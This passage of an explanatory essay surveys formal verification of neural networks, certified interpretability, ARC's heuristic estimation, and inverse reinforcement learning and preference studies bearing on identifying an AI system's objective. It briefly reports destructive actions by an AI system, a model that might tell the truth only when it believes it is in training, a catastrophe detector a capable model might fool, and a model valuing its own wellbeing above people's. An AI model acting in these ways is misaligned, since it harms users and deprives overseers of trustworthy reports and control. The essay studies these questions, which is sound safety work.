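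Ladner's team eventually want tools to supply a checkable proof with every finding that no counterexample exists. The table of four cases that bounded the small network's output at 2 was such a proof. A proof for a large network might contain millions of cases, and it would also have to account for rounding to hold for the deployed network.

### Why transformers are harder

Attention gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' values according to those weights. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write it in essentially this form:

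> sⱼ = q · kⱼ
> wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))
> output = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Here q is a list of numbers computed from the current token, and kⱼ and vⱼ are lists computed from token j. The second line is the softmax function.

Softmax is hard to bound because every weight depends on every score. Suppose attention mixes two tokens whose scores can each lie between −1 and 1. Each weight can then be between about 0.12 and 0.88, but the two always add up to 1. If both tokens carry the value 10, the output is therefore always 10. Interval bounds limit each weight separately, so they allow any output from 2.4 to 17.6.

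More precise shapes keep some of this link. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, explain that ordinary zonotopes are not expressive enough to handle softmax precisely, and that richer ones have relied on solvers whose running time grows exponentially. They try to replace those solvers with a faster optimisation method. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) instead builds all the weights from shared terms, so that a verifier can bound the difference between two weights directly. That method is sound, but it is applied to controllers, which are far smaller than language models.

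Attention also multiplies variables by each other. A ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights, which is why linear bounds suit it so well. Attention multiplies queries (q) by keys (k) and attention weights (w) by values (v), and all four depend on the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as independent gets a range of −1 to 1. As in other networks, the bounds get looser with each layer.

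Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. The verifier also has to store the linear bounds and each neuron's adjustable slopes.

Text brings a further difficulty because words can't be changed by small amounts, as pixels can, but only replaced with other words. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size of GPT-2's, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier which can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every text. A verifier that can inspect the model's internals may cover many texts at once, but only if a simple shape contains them all without also containing many meaningless inputs.

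### Attempts to reach language models

Vorobyov and Ilyushin borrowed two methods that developers use to train large models across several graphics processors. Dividing the calculation between two processors cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. The other method divides only the stored weights and assembles them one layer at a time. It cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent in wide networks and left the bounds identical to the last bit. It also worked with branch and bound on an image classifier for CIFAR-100. There, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights does not remove the main bottleneck. The experiments support the optimists' view that engineering helps, but the methods have not yet been shown to work on anything close to a language model.

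*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer in size, with certificates for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. These certificates do not yet cover the text the model produces.

The new work that Ladner's team cite includes ZonoGPT, from September 2026, by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT. The three researchers present ZonoGPT as a step towards a family of shapes for enclosing the values inside large GPT models, which would address the source of loose bounds.

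Agarwal's team instead replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a number attached to each transition. Computer scientists have long had methods for comparing and checking such machines. The construction starts from a transformer with a single attention layer and fills in a table of its outputs, with a row and a column for every text up to some length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a limit of two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The team also propose a test of whether an automaton matches a model's output distribution closely enough. The test relies on samples, so it gives only statistical evidence about the model, even if the later reasoning about the automaton is rigorous.

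In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify short programs, such as one that checks whether the brackets in a text match. The programs are written in C-RASP, a language that can express many of the things transformers learn to do. Their tool took at most 300 seconds to find and verify each program. The tool learns each program from examples of correct and incorrect texts, so a proof about the program applies to a trained transformer only if someone shows that the two behave alike.

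Jiang's team also note that verifying transformers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every such question correctly. But this result depends on allowing texts of unlimited length. With a limit on length and the finite precision of real computers, there are only finitely many cases, though far too many to list. A verifier can also be useful without answering every question. Verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable in general too, yet the tool still settled its examples. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete anyway.

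The unlimited length of texts is sometimes manageable. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study models such as Mamba, which keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each token. Suppose one number in that memory follows the rule

> new h = h/2 + u, with u between −1 and 1.

If h starts between −2 and 2, it stays there, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2. A proof about one step therefore covers a text of any length without extra computation. When a memory rotates its contents, however, interval bounds can become much too loose. In one of the paper's examples, the true values never exceed 5 times the size of the input change, but after 50 steps the interval bounds are more than 20,000 times that size.

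Xie and Alanwar trained small models to keep such certificates on one task. One type stayed above 80 per cent accuracy in every run, while Mamba fell below 78 per cent in two runs out of three. However, the successful models retained no detectable trace of the document after 4,096 tokens, and it is easier to certify that earlier text cannot mislead a model if the model forgets that text. The certificate for arbitrary sequences from a set of tokens was informative mainly when the set had one token. All of these certificates hold for exact arithmetic, not for the rounded arithmetic of a deployed model.

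### A verifier that scaled

Even if someone could verify a trillion-parameter model overnight, they would still need a property to prove. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) aims at formal certificates of fairness for language models and discusses attacks that swap words for synonyms. A guarantee that synonyms don't change a model's verdict is worth having, and better tools could extend it to larger models. But a model that gives the same harmful answer to every wording of a question would also satisfy that guarantee.

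The Topos Institute's slides break the problem into steps. Engineers start with a property of the whole system, such as a car staying on the road. They derive a property of the task the network performs, translate it into a property of the network's numerical inputs and outputs, and then prove that property. The slides have only "???" for the translation step, and a faster verifier helps only with the proof.

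Better specification languages help a little. The format that the competition introduced in 2026 can describe several networks at once, so people can now ask whether two networks always agree, but someone must still supply a second network that behaves well. Some advocates of proof would rather avoid the difficulty. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, for example, argues that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly and should use AI to produce verified software instead.

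### What would settle the disagreement

The optimists would have a strong case if someone verified a property of a transformer with at least a billion parameters that had not been simplified or trained to make verification easier. The property would have to cover more texts than anyone could test, and an independent program would have to check that the proof holds for the arithmetic the model actually uses.

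A single success could come from a lucky choice of property, so the trend across model sizes matters more. Researchers could train transformers of one design with 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters, and try to prove the same kind of property about each. If proof time grew in proportion to model size, a proof that now takes 100 seconds on one graphics card would take about five years for a model the size of gpt-oss-120B, or two days on a thousand cards. If proof time grew with the square of model size, it would take about eight years even on a million cards.

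The sceptics would be right if the share of provable properties fell towards zero as models grew, however much time the verifiers had. A theorem could also prove them right, but it would have to show that networks produced by ordinary training have no proofs of manageable length. NP-completeness does not show this, because it concerns only the worst case.

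## Whether an explanation of a network can support a proof

A verifier without information about how a network works has to bound its neurons one by one, which is a large part of why proofs get so long. Knowing the mechanism can make a proof much shorter. For the first of Bollig's small networks, a little algebra covered every pair of inputs at once. If researchers could explain parts of a large network equally well, a verifier might be able to use those explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a general logic for deriving formal claims about mechanisms from interpretability results. Several teams have nonetheless tried to derive such claims in particular cases.

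### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs. Such a proof covers more inputs than a local robustness proof, which applies only near one example, but its guarantee is weaker because a model proven to be 95 per cent accurate can still be wrong on 5 per cent of inputs.

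There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can run a model on all of them. That is a valid proof, but a very long one. To find shorter proofs, the team first worked out how the models operate. Each has a single attention layer, which attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets roughly 40 times as much weight as 37.

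Because attention produces a weighted average, the team could prove that a model which is right on certain simple sequences must be right on the rest. To prove the model right on (5, 40, 12, 7), for example, they only had to check sequences that keep the 40 and the final 7 and use at most one other number, such as (5, 40, 5, 7) and (12, 40, 12, 7). For even shorter proofs, they grouped these sequences when the other number was much smaller than the largest, since the model gives such numbers little attention, and counted a group as correct only if the model would be right in the group's worst case.

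| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Quantities left unexplained | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Group the simple sequences as well | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, with related parts bounded separately | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The models are the same in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. The guarantee in the last row is looser because, like interval bounds, it treats two parts of the calculation as independent when both depend on the same number.

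The second row is the most encouraging, because the proof is about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Gross's team also found that, among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful explanation tended to give tighter bounds. A proof can therefore test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at it, and cites further work with the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

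### Small errors in the worst case

The shortest proofs failed because they greatly overestimated the error from what the explanation left out. The models' attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and the result is very nearly a single pattern in which larger numbers score higher. Replacing the finished table of scores with that pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the separate errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

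Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each adding or subtracting 0.001. If their signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, it will be 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless someone can show why the errors cancel. Gross's team suspect that in many networks the errors just happen to look like noise, and that there is no short, human-readable reason why they cancel.

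This is a more serious problem than the small size of the test models, because the errors can grow with each extra layer. The test models had one layer and lacked two standard parts of a transformer, the normalisation steps and the blocks of ordinary neurons between attention layers.

### How closely a stand-in matches the model

Explanations of large language models usually describe a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, rather than the model itself. Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich asked how far the two can differ. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, they call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations H if

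> for every activation h in H, no number in h − SAE(h) is larger than δ in size.

SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. If an activation is (3.0, 1.0) and the autoencoder returns (2.7, 1.1), the largest difference is 0.3, so δ must be at least 0.3. For a transcoder, δ bounds the difference between its output and the output of the part of the network it replaces. A verifier can treat this difference as a single network and bound that network's output with zonotopes, the shapes that earlier verifiers used.

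Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and paraphrased each one in different ways. The smallest change replaced one word with a synonym, and the largest had a language model reword the whole sentence. They recorded the activations of these paraphrases at a chosen word and drew a box around them. An automated attack then searched the box for the activation that most changed which 20 features were strongest in the stand-in. The table gives the overlap between the lists of the 20 strongest features before and after the attack, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists with 10 features in common have an overlap of 0.33.

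| Model | Type of stand-in | One synonym | Whole sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
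| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These figures are averages over each model's layers, and they seem worrying for anyone who wants to audit a model by its features. In one example, a request about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, four of Gemma 2's eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology. Within a box based on swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", the attack found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. An attack can pick any point in the box, including points that no real sentence produces, so the example shows that the features are fragile close to real sentences but doesn't show that this synonym would fool an auditor.

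Some of the change may also be correct. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the one-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in for a fragile model should change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore certify the stand-in's match with the model as well as the overlap, since a stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would have perfect overlap but reveal nothing about the model.

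For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the certified gap at layer 1 was typically below 1, which is about as much as paraphrasing changes the activations. The gap grew in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff consider it arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. The attacks also found larger mismatches in later layers, so the growth isn't due only to a loose verifier. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, whose task is harder.

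Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the region that the verifier computes, much as certified training does for classifiers. The certified gap fell by about 90 per cent, and the average number of active features dropped from 74 to 14, which should make them easier to interpret. But the median gap was still around 50, while the activations in the box typically varied by only about 0.7 in either direction. The verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the box for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

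These certificates also cannot yet be combined into one for the whole model. The researchers built each box from activations recorded at that layer, instead of passing a set of sentences through the whole model and bounding what came out. To certify the whole model, they would have to show that everything leaving one block of layers fits inside the box for the next. At GPT-2's layer 6, the box was about five times too small for this. They suggest fixing this with tighter verifiers, larger boxes or retraining the model. Each check took only about a minute and a half on a laptop, and the method also worked on Llama's autoencoder with 131,072 features.

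In related work, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, instead of using a stand-in. Ladner and Althoff cite Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), who find circuits with provable guarantees, though in vision models.

### Certified attention patterns

Zhen Zhang, Yanliang Huang and colleagues, also in Munich, certify a part of the model that needs no stand-in. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Researchers often describe a head by what it attends to on a few inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* examines whether the description still holds when every number representing the input text may shift by up to some radius.

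One test compared two heads in the first layer of GPT-2, 0.1 and 0.10. Earlier work had given them the same label because both attend from a repeated word back to its first appearance. Zhang's team wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name. On the unchanged sentences, head 0.10 behaved as described in all 60 and head 0.1 in 36. At a radius of 0.0005, the team could certify that the most-attended word stays the same in all 60 sentences for head 0.10, but in only one for head 0.1. At 0.001, they could still certify this in 57 sentences for head 0.10. At 0.002, they could not certify it for either head in any sentence.

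The shared label hides this real difference, but the radii are tiny. Zhang's team calculate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the set contains no other sentence. The certificate rules out a pattern that depends on the exact decimal places of one input, but it doesn't show what the head would do if someone changed a word.

Whether the results count as proofs depends on the layer. In the first layer, the certificates for the most-attended word are fully analytical, meaning they follow from formulas that bound every case. For deeper layers and the model's output, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and must allow for the error this introduces. A worst-case formula for that error exists, but the reported results use an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. *Certified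 Mechanistic Interpretability* calls all its results sound, and attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius found no counterexample. But the results that rely on sampled estimates are strong evidence rather than proof, even with the safety factor.

| What the team certified in GPT-2 | Share certified | Share that attacks failed to break | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-attended word, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% | Analytical |
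| Most-attended word, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | Sampled error estimate |
| Next token, among the 20 likeliest | 90% | 90% | Sampled error estimate |

The share fell to 40 per cent when the last test covered GPT-2's full vocabulary. The first two rows use a radius of 0.001 and the last uses 0.002. The method's running time also grows quickly with model size. On a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, each input took about 45 minutes.

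### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, funded the work on compact proofs but has given up on proof in its own research. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes the organization's aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language. These explanations support estimates instead of guarantees.

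The main idea behind heuristic arguments is the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. This helps with the 10,000 small errors, where a proof has to allow for a total of 10, but a heuristic argument puts the total at around 0.1 unless there is a known reason for the errors to reinforce one another. According to ARC, its estimator resembles a proof checker in that it takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, but it returns a best guess that can be revised in light of better arguments.

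ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example with rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

> 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring this probability directly would take around 10¹⁸ random tests, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities. A proof based on those three figures alone could not show that the probability is below one in a million, because the conditions might always occur together. If they do, the heuristic estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. The town's gas plant and battery had the same problem, since one cold spell could stop both.

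Defenders of the approach can reply that some true statements may have no proof. Jacob Hilton of ARC cites the mathematician John Conway, who called a statement "probvious" if a convincing heuristic argument supports it. The fact that a large network's errors mostly cancel out may be probvious but unprovable. If so, researchers who insisted on proof would have to give up a claim they have good reason to believe.

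ARC judges its estimates against random sampling. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm has to derive its estimate from the network's structure. If it tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it is not allowed to conclude that the network always returns 1 unless the explanation gives a reason. ARC calls such an algorithm "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the term.

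In 2025, ARC found methods that match sampling on some random mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Its main result of 2026 concerns untrained networks, whose weights are still random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that passes averages, variances and correlations from layer to layer, whereas a verifier would pass worst-case limits. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It sometimes also estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure, with an error below 30 per cent. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC hadn't optimised it for real hardware.

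Nobody needs a safety guarantee for a random network, and trained ones are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks for researchers to explain. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Fully |
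| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the smallest network, ARC predicted the error rate from the weights alone. In the largest, it worked out what several neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but it couldn't use this to estimate accuracy well. ARC would regard an estimate for that network that matched sampling as a major breakthrough, even though any language model can do the same task as the network.

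### What each side would count as success

Researchers who want proofs will have succeeded if they find a bound that is close to the true value and takes much less computation than checking every case. Gross's team would next need to do this for a network with several layers and all the usual parts. Ladner and Althoff need a small δ at every layer and boxes that fit together from the first layer to the last. Either result would give outsiders something they could check.

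In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano sets a different standard for ARC's methods. They would have to find explanations for trained models automatically, work on models that learned from real-world data, and answer questions that sampling cannot. He is confident that good explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which makes it easier to test than most long-term research.

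Even if ARC succeeded on those terms, the result would not be a certificate. ARC's explanations may be as large and unreadable as the network. ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to check them, because it expects to build each explanation alongside the network during training. A regulator would receive a probability and have to trust the process that produced it. ARC also needs a separate detector for catastrophic outputs, which a more capable model might fool.

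### From a certified feature to a certified objective

Suppose the greenhouse grower finds a feature labelled "plants' temperature" and proves that it stays active throughout a box of situations. As with a probe, this would not show that the controller uses the feature to set the burner. Zhang's team saw a similar problem in a toy model with 1,218 parameters and two attention heads. The model relied less on the head with the more stable pattern, because the task required attention to shift with the input. Stability under small changes is therefore a poor guide to what drives behaviour.

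The stand-in may also be incomplete. Ladner and Althoff warn that even a faithful one may have no feature for something unsafe, so the grower could certify every feature on the list without learning that the controller tracks the fuel level. To rule this out, the grower would have to show that whatever the listed features leave unexplained is too small to change the burner setting. An unexplained remainder of this kind undermined the shortest proofs about a one-layer network. Even if the grower succeeded, the result would hold only for situations inside the box.

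ARC's approach could avoid features. It would estimate how often the controller lets the plants freeze, given a description of the situations it might face, and could account for failures too rare to appear in any test. Christiano hopes such explanations could also be used to predict when a model will stop telling the truth, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Such a prediction would come closer to describing an objective than any certified feature does, although it would still be about behaviour.

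## Whether an AI system has an objective that can be identified

Predicting a system's behaviour, even perfectly, may not be enough to identify its objective. Different objectives can produce the same behaviour, a network may have no single objective, and some theorems seem to rule out any general method of checking. All three doubts have fairly good replies, but the replies depend on assumptions about the system that would need justification.

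### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a system's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described every reward for which a given policy is optimal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives their condition in this form:

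> P₁V ≥ PₐV, for every other action a

V is the long-run value of each state under the policy. P₁V is the average value of the next state after the action the policy picks, and PₐV is the same average after another action. A reward therefore fits the policy if no other action leads to better states on average.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so "it wants nothing" is a valid explanation of any behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit. One is to prefer the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is sensible, but it is the observer's assumption, and the behaviour itself does not support it.

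Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguity comes from seeing too few situations, and an observer could remove it by watching an optimal system in enough different environments. The grower's lamp, for example, removes the ambiguity between the plants and the thermometer.

### Separating the planner from the reward

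These methods assume that a system is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They split a policy π into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into actions:

> p(R) = π

Suppose a greenhouse controller burns fuel when it is cold and idles when it is warm. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this:

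| Planner | Reward | When cold | When warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for burning when cold or idling when warm, otherwise 0 | Burns | Idles |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for burning when cold or idling when warm, otherwise 0 | Burns | Idles |
| Burns when cold and idles when warm, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Burns | Idles |

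The second controller always takes the action its objective ranks lowest, and the third has no objective. More observation cannot show which explanation is correct, because all three can be extended to any number of situations and still predict the same actions.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a policy isn't enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and each of the three in the table adds only a few instructions to the policy itself, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. A realistic account of a person would be much longer, because it would have to quantify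 every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a rational choice. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

Two points make the result less damaging for AI systems. If an objective is the outcome that behaviour serves to bring about, the first two controllers have the same one, because both keep the greenhouse warm. Auditors can also examine the weights and training records, not only the policy. But the objective is still hard to identify whenever a system does something bad. If the plants freeze one night, the controller may have had the wrong objective, or it may have misjudged the forecast. The destructive actions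 of Claude Mythos 5 also raised the question of whether the cause was a wrong objective or a misjudgement.

### Evidence that narrows the set

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing two or more systems that share a reward is enough to determine that reward up to a constant. The systems must act in different environments or differ in how much they value the future.

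Suppose that heating in the evening gives a controller a warm night, worth a, and a warm morning, worth b. An observer infers from how often it heats how strongly it prefers to. If the controller values the morning at 0.9 of its full worth because it comes later, the observer might find that

> a + 0.9b = 1.9

This fits a = 1.9 and b = 0, but also a = 1 and b = 1. A less patient controller, which counts the morning at only half its worth, gives a second equation:

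> a + 0.5b = 1.5

Only a = 1 and b = 1 fit both. The paper gives an easily checked condition for whether the observations differ enough to leave only one solution.

This answers the claim that behaviour can never reveal a reward, but it requires two systems known to share a reward, or one system known to keep the same reward in a new environment. With a trained network, whether the reward is shared or unchanged is part of what the auditor is trying to find out.

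### A coin at the end of the level

Two objectives can lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior later, as an experiment with the video game CoinRun shows. In the game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin but still competently reached the end of the level.

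Scores alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 such levels and then got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. A *CoinRun* agent trained with a new method did not need rewards in the new levels. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

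Varying the training situations can therefore favour the intended objective, if developers know what to vary. Moving the coin away from the end of the level doesn't reveal whether an agent that ignores the coin is trying to run right or to reach the final wall.

### Evidence for coherent preferences

A language model may have no objective, or several, because it learned from text by millions of people who wanted different things. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model many times which of two outcomes it preferred, and presented each pair in both orders.

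They fitted each model's answers with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number so that the preferred outcome has the higher one. Since answers vary, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

> P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the normal distribution function. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

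A utility function can fit well only if preferences rarely form cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With random answers, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. More capable models also valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations.

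A developer would not have chosen these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

### More than one ranking

Some later studies found that these preferences depend on how researchers ask about them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), every model tested was risk-averse, but the main failures came from economically irrelevant features of the question. The method measures a model's choice before it reasons, so a model that reasons first might do better.

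Models are also inconsistent when they judge on somebody else's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether a model that has read a description of a person's tastes assigns a stable dollar value to each item. If the person finds a lamp at $30 as good an offer as a kettle at $20, they should still find the two equally good when both cost $10 more. The models' judgements did not fit this pattern. This is evidence against using models as stand-ins for people, but only indirect evidence about a model's own preferences.

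Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for a pattern in the inconsistency. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items of each of four kinds: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model has one ranking plus random noise and, for example, picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time.

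The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. For example, gpt-oss-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla's team suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

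> A over B over C
> B over C over A
> C over A over B

Suppose a model answers each question using one of three rankings, chosen with equal probability: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It will then pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Every option wins half its comparisons on average, so a single utility function fitted to these choices would represent the model as indifferent, even though each answer follows a firm ranking. An auditor who relied on the average would miss all three rankings.

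The team estimated how many rankings each model's answers required. The estimate is 2 if a model uses two rankings equally often, and closer to 1 if it mostly uses one of them.

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Which joke is funnier | Which city is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |

In the last column, OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order, so extra rankings can reflect muddled knowledge as well as competing values. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

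Their results contradict those of Mazeika's team less sharply than they seem to. A single ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still fail a strict test on the rest. Mazeika's outcomes also varied widely, which probably made them easier to rank than 50 potential victims of one accident. Chawla's models were fairly small, and Mazeika's team found that more capable models were more coherent. The moral choices of Gemma 4 31B fit one ranking, so models don't inevitably have several.

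### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a consistent ranking may not be an objective. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first reproduced the coherent preferences in seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was sometimes high and sometimes low in the model's ranking. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing the promise.

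| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked rather than low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" rather than "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, rather than none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The appeal to do well had a clear effect in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to improve and the judges could notice improvement. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, which shows that a promised outcome can influence them. But most models probably learn in training to avoid such causes, so this isn't evidence that their own rankings motivate them.

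The findings of Mazeika's team may still hold for choices, since naming a painting to save requires no effort. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. Someone who wants to certify an objective can therefore use a questionnaire to form hypotheses, which then need testing in the kind of work the system will do.

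### Rice's theorem
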